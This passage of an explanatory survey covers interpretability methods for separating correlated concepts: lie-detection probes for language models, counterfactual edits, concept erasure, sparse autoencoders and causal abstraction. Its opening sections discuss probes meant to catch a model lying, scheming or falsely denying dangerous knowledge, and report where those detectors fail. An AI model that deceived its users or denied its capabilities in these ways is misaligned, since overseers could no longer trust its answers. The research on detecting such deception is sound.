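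The new probe is a logistic regression, like most of the others, and differs mainly in its training data. One third consists of plain statements about the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary and the symbols of chemical elements, some true and some false. Another third consists of negated versions of such statements. The rest are yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" before a question whose correct answer is yes. Von Klinski and colleagues inserted both possible answers and labelled each by its factual correctness. The true answer violates the instruction, and the model assigns more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability to the false one, which follows it. The training data thus contain both true answers that follow instructions and true answers that violate them.

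The improvement came partly from the training data and partly from where the activations were read. Starting from the detector in the first row of the table, von Klinski and colleagues changed one thing at a time. Reading the activations at the end of the model's turn, instead of at the last word of the statement, raised the score on the original prompts from 0.63 to 0.90, but the compliance score only reached 0.16. Adding the questions with misleading instructions then raised the compliance score to 1.00 and the score on the original prompts to 0.98.

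The perfect scores in the last three columns are less impressive than they look, because the training data separate truth from the same concepts that two of these sets test. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge this. The results with characters are better evidence, since they involve new subjects and a different kind of instruction. The new probe's average AUROC on the characters was at least 0.90 for all three models, although its score for the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3 was only 0.69.

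### Lies, jokes and recited lines

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate falsehood from the intention to deceive. It tested two existing deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B on responses that are false but deceive nobody. One probe had been trained with instructions to be honest or dishonest, the other with role-play. In the test responses, the model was sarcastic, played a game called "Wrong Answers Only", or recited an actor's line in which a student gives a teacher a made-up excuse. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of the responses in these three conditions as deceptive.

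The probes did better when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line, with false positive rates below 36%. Part of the reason may be that Gupta and colleagues averaged each probe's score over the whole response. A paraphrase often comes with harmless commentary, which would lower the average, whereas a recital contains only the line. When the model played a medieval peasant, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of responses and the other probe flagged only 4%.

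All the responses in these tests are labeled "honest", so a probe that never flagged anything would have passed. The tests are useful only alongside others that contain deception.

They also define lying differently from von Klinski and colleagues. A false answer from a medieval character counts as a lie under one definition and as honest under the other, so no detector can satisfy both. A researcher has to decide whether the target is falsehood or the intention to deceive before choosing which cells to fill. Someone who wants to protect users from false information may prefer to target falsehood, while someone looking for a scheming model may prefer to target the intention to deceive.

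### The costs of control

Controlled inputs are often unnatural. Many of the controversial digits look like noise to people, and the lie detector tests insert answers that a model would hardly ever give. A label that predicts a unit best on such inputs may not be the best in ordinary use. In the digit experiment, the network that best predicted people's answers overall did worse on ordinary digits than networks trained only to classify. Crossing also changes how common each combination is, so a wrong label's error rate on crossed photographs is a poor guide to how often it would mislead someone working with ordinary photographs.

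Rewriting can introduce new confounds. When DeepSeek-V3 first turned user requests into benchmark questions, it sometimes filled in an answer. The usual probe then classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation, and this rose to 94% or 95% after Devbunova removed the answers. The answers had hidden part of the effect, but another artefact could just as easily create a false one. Applying the same kind of rewriting to every cell would keep such artefacts from correlating with one of the concepts.

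The most serious limitation is that researchers can only cross, match or reverse concepts that someone has thought of. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" detector scored at least 0.99 on all three of the special test sets but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounds probably remain. Playing a character throughout may change which answers the model treats as lies in a way that a single stated belief about a sum does not.

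*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports a similar reversal for probes tested on responses in which a model falsely denies knowing how to carry out a dangerous task. Ordinary linear probes had AUROCs of about 0.14. A probe trained on part of the same dataset, using activations from a follow-up question, reached about 0.95. The information needed to detect the lies was available, but the ordinary probes must have relied on something negatively correlated with lying in this dataset, and nobody has identified what it is.

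Random assignment in a medical trial balances even the differences between patients that nobody has measured. Researchers can't randomly assign trains to existing photographs, but they can edit a train into or out of a photograph, which keeps everything the edit doesn't touch the same.

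## Counterfactual edits to inputs and to activations

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" both for edits to a network's input, such as painting a train out of a photograph, and for edits to its activations, such as removing the information about trains.

### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair consists of two inputs meant to differ in one concept and in nothing else. For text, researchers often call this a minimal pair. "The boy with the keys" and "the boys with the keys", for example, differ only in the number of the subject. If x is the original input and x′ the edited one, the effect of the edit on a unit is

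f(x′) − f(x).

Suppose that "train", "tracks", "train and tracks" and "train or tracks" all fit a unit, because trains and tracks always appear together in the probing data. If the unit stays on when the train is edited out of a photograph of a train on tracks, only "tracks" and "train or tracks" remain possible, and if it turns off, only "train" and "train and tracks" do. Replacing the tracks in the original photograph with bare gravel then separates the remaining two. Two clean edits can reduce four explanations to one, although a noisy unit would need many photographs.

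New photographs of empty railway lines could fill the same cell, but they would also differ from the original in weather, camera and location, which a clean pair keeps the same.

Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, had crowdworkers write such pairs by editing 2,299 restaurant reviews. Each edit was meant to change one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep everything else constant. Five workers then rated each text on all four aspects, and the majority rating matched the goal for 99% of the edits. Two texts counted as a pair only if they came from the same review and their ratings differed on a single aspect.

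A BERT model trained to predict star ratings raised its prediction by 1.90 stars when a review was edited to change the food from bad to good, and by 0.75 stars when the noise was changed in the same way. Abraham and colleagues then tested whether existing explanation methods could predict such effects without seeing the edited reviews. Most did worse than a simple baseline that finds another real review with the ratings intended for the edited one, then compares the model's outputs on that review and the original.

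### Edits that change two concepts

Suppose that a program removes trains from photographs but takes the tracks out as well in a share q of cases. If the unit's responses to the two concepts simply add up, the average measured effect is

(effect of removing the train) + q × (effect of removing the tracks).

With q = 0.3, a pure tracks unit turns off in 30% of the edited photographs and looks like a weak train detector. With q = 1, the pairs are as aliased as the original data. Labelling the edited photographs for both concepts, as with generated images, shows which pairs to discard, but it doesn't catch other changes, such as a blurred patch where the train was. Painting out an irrelevant object of the same size would show whether the unit responds to the blur.

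Language models make similar mistakes when they rewrite text. *RATE* (2024) studies reward models, which score the answers of other language models, by having a language model rewrite answers to change one attribute. The rewrites also alter grammar or tone, which a reader may miss on a quick reading. A second rewrite that restores the original attribute can test for this. If only that attribute had changed, the scores should have returned to their original distribution, but they did not. Comparing the once-rewritten text with the twice-rewritten text is therefore fairer, because both contain the unintended changes the rewriter tends to make.

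### When one concept causes the other

When one concept normally brings another with it, it can be unclear whether editing the first should also change the second. Removing a train from a scene leaves the tracks where they are. But if the tracks had never been there, the train probably wouldn't be there either, so an editor who removes the tracks has to decide what to do about the train.

The direct effect of a concept is the change in activation when the other concepts stay fixed. The total effect also includes the changes that follow from the edit. To compare them, suppose that the correlation in the 1,000 photographs arises entirely because tracks bring trains. A train appears in 95% of the photographs with tracks and in about 1% of those without, a difference of 0.94. For a unit with activation a × train + b × tracks,

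direct effect of tracks = b

total effect of tracks = b + 0.94a.

The direct and total effects of a train are both a, because trains don't bring tracks.

| Unit's activation | Train, direct | Train, total | Tracks, direct | Tracks, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |
| tracks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 × train + 0.3 × tracks | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.96 |

Total effects reintroduce the correlation between tracks and trains. Tracks have a total effect of 0.94 on a unit that does not respond to them directly, and a larger total effect than trains on a unit that responds mainly to trains. Choosing a label for a unit therefore requires direct effects, which are measured by removing the tracks while leaving the train in place. Total effects suit questions about what would happen if the world were different. For example, a study of whether a hiring model disadvantages women may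 want to include any disadvantage that arises because women have had fewer chances to gain work experience.

The direct effect of one concept can depend on the value at which the other is held fixed. If a unit is on only when both a train and tracks are present, removing the tracks has an effect of −1 when there is a train and no effect otherwise. For nested concepts, the direct effect may not exist, because a photograph can't be edited to remove the animal but keep the dog.

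In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for total effects by writing the causal rules themselves. One of its three datasets contains job applicants' personal statements, and in it gender affects an applicant's rating only through concepts such as education and work experience. A program draws a value for every concept, and GPT-4o writes a statement to match. To produce the counterfactual, the program changes the gender, keeps the random draws the same, and recomputes the concepts that depend on gender. GPT-4o then writes the statement again with the same persona and outline.

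Toker and colleagues also used another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to edit the original texts. In theory, the best instruction for estimating a total effect is to hold the confounders (concepts that influence both the edited concept and the text) constant and let the mediators (concepts that the edited one influences) vary. They adopted this instruction as the best one, but in their comparison its average error was 0.57, slightly worse than the 0.54 for the instruction to hold every other concept constant (0 is perfect). Gemini may have predicted the changes in the mediators poorly.

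Overall, these edits had an error of 0.55, while the best method for finding similar existing texts had 0.34. Earlier work on CEBaB had instead found that edits by language models did best. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models merely imitate how people edit short reviews. The results may also differ partly because CEBaB's crowdworkers kept everything else constant, so their pairs come closer to measuring direct effects.

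### Erasing a concept from the activations

Many concepts are hard to edit in the input. Nobody knows, for example, exactly how a tweet would read if its author had a different gender. Concept erasure avoids this problem by editing activations so that a given class of probe can no longer predict the concept from them. One common method is iterative null-space projection (INLP), which *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) summarises as a loop:

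1. Train a linear probe with weights w to predict the concept from the activations h.
2. Remove the part of each activation that lies along w, giving h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w. The probe now gives the same output for every input.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations and repeat, until no linear probe can predict the concept.

Amnesic probing then runs the rest of the network on the edited activations. If performance falls, the researcher concludes that the network was using the concept.

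*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that needs no loop. No linear probe can beat a constant guess if the average activation is the same with and without the concept, and LEACE makes these averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations. For a concept that is either present or absent, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d],

where d is the difference between the two averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Every activation therefore moves along d.

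Consider a layer with only two activations. The first is 1 for photographs with a train and 0 for the rest, and the second does the same for tracks. In the 1,000 photographs, the average is (1, 0.95) with a train and (0, 0.01) without one, so d is (1, 0.94). Erasing "train" gives the following:

| Photographs | Number | Before | After erasing "train" |
|---|---|---|---|
| train and tracks | 190 | (1, 1) | (0.20, 0.25) |
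| only train | 10 | (1, 0) | (0.20, −0.75) |
| only tracks | 10 | (0, 1) | (0.20, 1.19) |
| neither | 790 | (0, 0) | (0.20, 0.19) |

The first activation is now constant, as intended. But the second has also lost most of its information about tracks, since the two largest groups used to be at 1 and 0 and are now at 0.25 and 0.19. Suppose the later layers don't use the first activation and report a railway whenever the second exceeds 0.5. They were right about tracks on every photograph before the edit, but now they miss 190 of the 200 railways, and their accuracy of 81% is barely better than always answering "no". A researcher who uses amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the network relied on trains.

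A better linear eraser can't avoid this, because the second activation predicts trains very well. *LEACE* also gives a version for known labels, which subtracts the part of each activation that the concept label linearly predicts, but it would produce exactly the same table here.

### What erasure leaves behind

The edit has not even removed all information about trains. Among the 200 photographs with tracks, the second activation is 0.25 if there is a train and 1.19 if there isn't, so anyone who knows that a photograph has tracks can still tell from this activation whether it has a train.

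He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that erasure faces this conflict whenever two concepts are correlated. Suppose that A is the concept to erase and B the one to keep. Let q be the share of inputs with B, and let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the shares with A among inputs with and without B. Let c₁ and c₀ be the covariances between A and the edited activations in those two groups, and m₁ and m₀ the groups' average activations. If no linear probe can predict A from all the inputs together, then

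(1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ = −q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀).

Because A and B are correlated, ρ₁ and ρ₀ differ, so the right-hand side is zero only if m₁ = m₀, meaning that linear information about B is gone too. Otherwise, A stays linearly predictable in at least one of the groups. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proposes a method that protects the linear signal for B, but the equation still applies, and He and colleagues point out that the method must leave A readable within a group.

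They tested this on chest X-rays, where 88% of the images with a chest tube also show a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), compared with 11% of those without a tube. After LEACE erased the tube concept, the tube was still detectable among images with the same diagnosis, and linear probes for the diagnosis got worse. Their variant, which equalises the averages separately for each diagnosis, recovered most of that loss. In the railway example, this variant would leave the second activation untouched and replace the first with the value that the second predicts. A network that reads only the second activation would then behave exactly as before, as it should.

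The variant needs some discordant inputs and labels for both concepts. With enough discordant inputs, one could also fit ordinary LEACE on a crossed set with 250 photographs per cell. The averages would then differ only in the first activation, and the edit would leave the second unchanged. Erasure therefore still requires controlled stimuli.

### Probes that learn a correlated feature

INLP depends on its probes, and *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that probes can fail even in very favourable conditions. The proof assumes that the network represents the concept and its main task in separate activations, and that the concept's activations predict the concept perfectly. A probe then gains no accuracy by using the task's activations. But a probe that maximises its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest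 examples, will still use them if they also separate those examples correctly by concept.

If the photographs produce only the activations (1, 1) and (0, 0) in the two-activation layer, a boundary based on the train activation alone lies 0.5 from each point, while a diagonal boundary lies 0.71 from each. The probe therefore gives equal weight to trains and tracks. INLP then removes the direction (1, 1), which moves both points to (0, 0) and erases all information about either concept.

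Kumar and colleagues prove that, in general, the first projection damages the task's activations and later projections can't repair them. If the probe gives some weight to both the concept's activations and the task's, the first projection mixes the concept into the task's activations. A classifier that predicted profession without using gender can then start to depend on gender.

Kumar and colleagues checked this on classifiers for which the concept was not useful. One was a RoBERTa-based classifier that predicted whether one sentence contradicts another. It was trained only on examples without negation words such as "no" and "never", so negation could not help it. They then used INLP to erase negation, with data in which the labels for negation and contradiction agreed on a share κ of the examples. A κ of 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means full aliasing. For every κ they tried above 0.5,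 the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50%, which is chance level. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded from this drop that the classifier relied on negation.

Stopping the erasure early doesn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task with κ = 0.8, by the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, it already depended more on the unwanted concept than it had before the erasure.

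The probes were misleading even before erasure. A probe for negation on the same kind of classifier had about 50% accuracy at κ = 0.5, so the activations apparently contained no usable information about negation. Its accuracy rose with κ, as one would expect if the probe detected contradiction instead, since such a probe is right whenever the two labels agree. At κ = 0.9, it would reach 90% accuracy without any information about negation.

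### Flipping a concept instead of erasing it

One can also change the activations so that they indicate the opposite value, for example a plural subject instead of a singular one. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but moves each activation across the probes' decision boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. Gradient-based methods train a nonlinear probe and adjust the activation in small steps until the probe predicts the new value.

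Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared flipping with erasure in BERT. The model had to choose the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [...] the door". The target was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the property to preserve was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). They scored each edit with separate probes, which they had trained on data where the two properties were independent:

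- Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the probe's prediction for the target and the ideal one. The ideal is certainty about the new value after a flip and an even split after an erasure.
- Selectivity measures how little the prediction for the other property changes, with 1 meaning no change.
- Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low.

These scores are from BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are gradient-based methods, and RLACE is another linear erasure method.

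| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | flip, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | flip, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | flip, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | flip, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | erase, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erase, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in the last three, but no method was reliable in every layer. Stronger edits changed the target property more completely but also did more damage to the other property. AlterRep, for example, had perfect completeness but a selectivity of only 0.72. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) concludes more generally that a change in behaviour after a powerful edit may come from the change to the target or from damage to other properties.

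Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure scored badly because no real input corresponds to an erased activation. Replacing "boy" with "boys" gives a plural subject, but no English noun makes the subject neither singular nor plural. The scoring probes were not trained on such activations, so some of the low completeness may reflect probe error rather than information that the edit left behind. The model's later layers were not trained on them either, which makes their output hard to interpret. Interchange interventions avoid invented values by copying the activation from another real input.

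### Results on recent models

Kumar and colleagues used RoBERTa, BERT and simple word vectors, and Canby and colleagues used only BERT. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) provides the strongest newer evidence on language models. It tested erasure on 13 models with up to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The erased concepts were gender, sycophancy and safety, and the paper measured the damage to one related concept for each, such as profession for gender.

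When they allowed a loss of at most one percentage point on the related concept, a nonlinear probe could still predict the erased concept. Its accuracy was on average 18 points above the majority guess after LEACE and 14 points above it after INLP, both of which target only linear information. Their own method follows a nonlinear probe but moves each activation only along directions in which the activations of similar real inputs vary. Its best version reduced this margin to 1.6 points, and to zero when they allowed a loss of three points, although it couldn't stay within these limits in every case.

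Gender was the hardest concept to erase, as expected from its correlation with profession. The best version brought the probe down to chance on only three of the 13 models with a permitted loss of one point, and on 12 with a permitted loss of five. The conflict between removing one concept and preserving a correlated one therefore persists in recent language models. He and colleagues found the same conflict in recent image models, including two trained on medical images.

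Both groups measured the damage with probes trained on the edited activations, not by running the rest of the original network on them, so their results don't show how often amnesic probing would wrongly attribute a change in a recent model's predictions to a concept. Toker and colleagues did measure changes in predictions, using LEACE on DeBERTa, T5 and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. When they used LEACE to estimate how much individual symptoms affect a predicted diagnosis, the average error was 0.65, compared with 0.36 for their best matching method across a slightly larger group of models. Steering also edits activations, and measuring several concepts at once can show whether it has similar side effects.

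## What feature-learning methods do with correlated concepts

All the methods so far require someone to name a concept before testing whether a unit matches it. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of features from a network's activations alone, and researchers label the features afterwards. But correlated concepts affect which features it learns, so a feature may blend two concepts before anyone labels it.

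### How a sparse autoencoder learns

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a layer's activations h into a list of feature activations z, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when it is. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

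‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most feature activations to zero, and λ sets its strength. Some versions have no penalty and instead keep only the k largest feature activations. Researchers hope that each learned feature will match one concept if the network represents each concept as a direction and only a few concepts are present in each input.

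The objective rewards sparse and accurate reconstructions, whether or not the features match concepts. Suppose that a layer represents "train" and "tracks" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and adds them when a photograph shows both. For the 1,000 photographs from the worked example (190 with both, 10 with each alone, 790 with neither), these are the totals for some possible sets of features, ignoring the offsets b:

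| Features | Squared error | Sum of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| train | 200 | 200 |
| an even blend of train and tracks | 10 | 283 |
| train; tracks | 0 | 400 |
| train and tracks; only train; only tracks | 0 | 289 |

### Too few features: hedging

If there is room for only one feature, the blend is much better than "train". A pure train feature omits the tracks from 200 reconstructions. The blend perfectly reconstructs all 190 photographs that contain both concepts and has an error of 0.5 on each of the 20 that contain only one.

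In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained autoencoders with a single feature on artificial activations made from two concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the feature matched the more common one. When the second concept occurred only together with the first, the feature also contained the second, at about a quarter of the strength. When the two concepts tended not to occur together, the feature contained a negative amount of the second.

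They also tried a positive correlation, which works out at about 0.13. In that case, a strong sparsity penalty prevented the blending, and so did adding a second feature. But this correlation is far weaker than the 0.94 between "train" and "tracks", so the result doesn't show that having enough features always solves the problem.

Autoencoders for language models almost certainly have fewer features than the model has concepts, since even very wide ones seem to miss some. To measure hedging, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained autoencoders and continued training. If an old feature had blended in a concept that a new feature now represents, the old feature's decoder direction should lose that component. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, they found such shifts at every width from 128 to 65,536 features, though much smaller ones in wide autoencoders. In one case, a new feature represented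 style sheets in web pages, and the old feature that lost the most to it represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

### Features with holes: absorption

Extra features cause a different problem, shown in the last row of the table. A third feature cuts the penalty from 400 to 289 without adding error, because a photograph with both concepts now activates one feature instead of two. However, none of the three features activates for every photograph of a train.

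This can happen with only two features if one concept never occurs without the other. Suppose 200 photographs show a train on tracks, ten show only tracks, and none show only a train. The features "train on tracks" and "tracks without a train" reconstruct everything, and their activations add up to 293, compared with 410 for "train" and "tracks". The second feature is off for 95% of the photographs with tracks, even though it looks like a tracks detector.

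Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* and found a clear case in Gemma-2-2B. One feature appeared to detect words that start with S, but it stayed off for "short", although the model can spell the word. A feature for the word "short" was on instead, and its decoder direction contained part of the "starts with S" direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than setting any other feature to zero. After they removed the S component from the "short" feature, setting the feature to zero had no significant effect, so that component had caused the drop.

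The labels "starts with S" and "starts with S, except for 'short'" differ only on inputs that contain "short", so someone who reads the inputs that activate the feature most will not notice the exception. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of a feature that is on for 95% of words starting with S and off for an arbitrary 5%. Such exceptions are especially worrying in a feature meant to flag deception, because they could be the cases that matter.

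The 2024 study found absorption in every language-model autoencoder it tested, including hundreds of public ones. Its measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the main feature is completely off and a single other feature clearly takes over. Researchers still test new designs for absorption, as in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

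Making an autoencoder wider reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders were designed to reduce absorption by requiring small inner groups of features to reconstruct the activations on their own. But each inner group is in effect a narrow autoencoder, so it hedges more. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues gave the inner groups less weight in training, which improved several benchmark scores. They do not expect any single weighting to remove both problems.

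### What unlabelled data cannot determine

A better training objective can't solve this in general. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2018) proved that unlabelled data do not determine the underlying factors without assumptions about both the model and the data.

A simple example shows why. Suppose that two independent factors, a and b, generate the data, and that each follows a standard normal distribution. Now define

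u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent and standard normal, and they can generate any data that a and b can. But changing a alone changes both u and v, so a representation that separates a from b mixes up u and v. More unlabelled data would fit both descriptions equally well. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) gives a general version of this argument. The argument applies even though the factors are independent, so correlation is not the only source of non-identifiability.

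Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that the right description is the sparsest one. In the railway example this is false, because the features "train" and "tracks" give a less sparse description than features for their combinations.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025) lists several kinds of data that can make the factors identifiable again. Pairs of inputs can show which factors change separately. Interventions set one factor directly, which breaks its usual connection with the others. Data from several environments can help if the factors are related differently in each, as trains and tracks are in a railway station and a toy shop. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires, 2026) gives a general theorem about when methods such as sparse autoencoders can identify concepts.

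*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of pairs to language models. The autoencoder takes the difference between the activations on two texts and represents it as changes in as few concepts as possible. Concepts that are the same in both texts cancel out. Researchers don't need to know which concepts changed, and several may change at once.

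This method provably recovers the concepts, apart from their order and scale, under certain assumptions. The most important one here is that for any two concepts, some pairs differ in the first but not the second, and others in the second but not the first. If every photograph shows both a train and tracks or neither, each pair differs in both concepts or neither, and the guarantee doesn't apply. The proof also assumes that changes vary continuously in size, which isn't true of concepts that are simply present or absent.

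In one test with correlated concepts, the shift autoencoder's features had an average correlation of 0.90 with the true concepts, compared with 0.58 for a public sparse autoencoder and 0.77 for linear probes. However, each pair in this test changed at most one concept, so the pairs already separated the concepts. On real examples of sycophancy and refusal, the probes did much better than the shift autoencoder.

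### An experiment with adjustable correlations

Mueller and colleagues tested how much correlation such methods can tolerate. A program generated 382,884 training sentences from grammatical templates and labelled each one for four concepts:

- voice: active or passive
- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other

One example sentence was "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." The main experiment varied the correlation between the science domain and positive sentiment from 0 to 1. Probes and several kinds of autoencoder were trained on the activations these sentences produced in two fairly small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The language models stayed the same throughout.

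For each value of a concept, they chose the feature that correlated best with it in the training sentences, then measured the correlation again on 1,007 test sentences in which the concepts were independent. The score is the average of these test correlations. A perfect method would score 1 however strongly the concepts were correlated in training.

Linear probes scored highest by a wide margin, as expected, since they learn from the labels. Their scores were fairly stable up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then fell. In a second experiment, which correlated the past tense with the passive voice, their scores dropped sharply once the correlation reached 0.9. The shift autoencoder scored highest among the methods without labels, and its score stayed steady until the correlation reached 1. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the shift autoencoders used each model's final layer and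 the other methods used a middle layer.

A second set of measures showed that most features carried information about only one concept, but most concepts were spread over many features. When probes were allowed to use more features, their performance generally stopped improving much after about ten. A researcher who labels a single feature "science" may therefore have found only part of what represents science.

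### Were the concepts ever fully correlated?

According to a footnote in the same paper, no method can be expected to separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but in theory a couple of examples in which they differ are enough. The shift autoencoder's steady score at correlations below 1 is consistent with this. The theory behind the autoencoder gives no guarantee for concepts that always change together, so one would expect the score to fall when the correlation reaches 1.

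However, Mueller and colleagues' description of their data leaves it unclear whether the correlation was complete even at the highest setting. They created the correlation by making positive sentiment more common in science sentences while keeping all three sentiments equally common in the other domains. At the highest setting, every science sentence would then be positive, but so would a third of the sentences in other domains, and those would be discordant inputs.

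The shift autoencoder learns from random pairs of sentences. Some pairs would differ in domain but not sentiment (a positive science sentence and a positive fantasy sentence), and others in sentiment but not domain (a positive and a negative fantasy sentence). The two concepts would therefore change separately, as the theory requires.

If the four domains are equally common, the correlation under this scheme can't exceed 0.58. Even if nearly all the sentences were about science, it couldn't exceed about 0.82. The settings of 0.9 and 1 would then not be ordinary correlations. But Mueller and colleagues say they selected sentences to match the target correlation as closely as possible, so the discordant sentences may have disappeared at the highest setting.

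In that case, even a fairly high score at that setting would be weak evidence that the concepts had been separated. A single feature that responded equally to science and to positive sentiment would still have a correlation of about 0.7 with each in the test sentences, and the scoring method lets one feature count for both. In the paper's examples of generated text, steering with ordinary autoencoders trained on completely correlated concepts tended to change several concepts at once, which also suggests that complete correlation does some harm.

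### Steering one concept changes others

Mueller and colleagues then tested whether they could change one concept without affecting the others. For each value of a concept, they chose one feature and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. Separate probes on the final layer measured how the representation of every concept changed. The selectivity of a feature is

(size of the change in its own concept) / (sum of the sizes of the changes in all other concepts),

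where each value, such as "past tense", counts separately, and other values of the feature's own concept do not count. These are the average selectivities at two levels of correlation in the training data:

| Autoencoder | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Shift | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

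A selectivity of 0.30 means the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine other values, so each averages roughly 40% of the intended effect. Some individual features were much more selective, with scores above 1.

Raising the correlation did not generally make selectivity worse, and the side effects were already large when the concepts were almost independent, so correlated training data can't be their main cause. Some side effects may come from the strength of the steering, since setting a feature to five times its usual maximum produces activations that the later layers have rarely or never processed.

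The side effects were still very predictable. When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, each concept changed by almost exactly the sum of its changes when they steered with each feature alone. The R² between the predicted and actual changes, where 1 is a perfect prediction, was between 0.93 and 1.00.

Features can have additive steering effects without being selective. Suppose one feature raises the log-odds of "science" by 2 and of "positive" by 1, while another raises "science" by 0.5 and "positive" by 2. If steering with both raises "science" by 2.5 and "positive" by 3, the effects are additive, but each feature still changes both concepts.

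Mueller and colleagues interpret the additivity as evidence that the features act on separate parts of the activation space. The evidence seems weaker than that, because if the later layers respond roughly linearly, the effects of any two directions will add up, even if the directions are identical.

The correlational scores looked good because they measure when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder. Steering instead adds the feature's decoder direction to the activations, and the effect depends on how later layers use that direction. A feature can be active only for science sentences and still have a decoder direction that later layers treat partly as positive sentiment. In a real example, the "short" feature responds only to that word, so its label accurately describes what activates it, but the feature also supplies the information that the word starts with S.

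## Testing an explanation by swapping activations

Later layers may use a feature for something that its label leaves out, as with "short". An interchange intervention tests what later layers do with a unit. The researcher runs the model on one input while replacing the unit's activation with its value from another input, then checks whether the output is what the explanation predicts.

For this test, the explanation has to be a small algorithm with variables, for example "the variable T is true if the photograph shows a train, and the network answers 'yes' if T is true". A label such as "train" is not enough, because it alone does not predict the output.

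### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when such an algorithm explains a network. Each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a unit, and an alignment map τ translates the network's activations into values of the variables. Algorithm A is a causal abstraction of network N if, for every input x and every allowed intervention i on the units,

τ(N(x) after i) = A(τ(x)) after τ(i).

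Intervening on the network and then translating the result should give the same answer as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) treats this consistency as the fundamental rule of abstraction.

A tiny network from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows how the test works. It receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons:

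h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. The proposed algorithm stores the first input in a variable V₁ and the second in V₂, then answers "V₁ and V₂". Suppose we pair V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. One interchange intervention on h₁ goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a source input, (1, 1), and record h₁ = 0.60.
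2. Take a base input, (0, 1), for which h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94.
3. Run the network on the base input with h₁ set to 0.60. The sum is 1.54, so the network answers "false".
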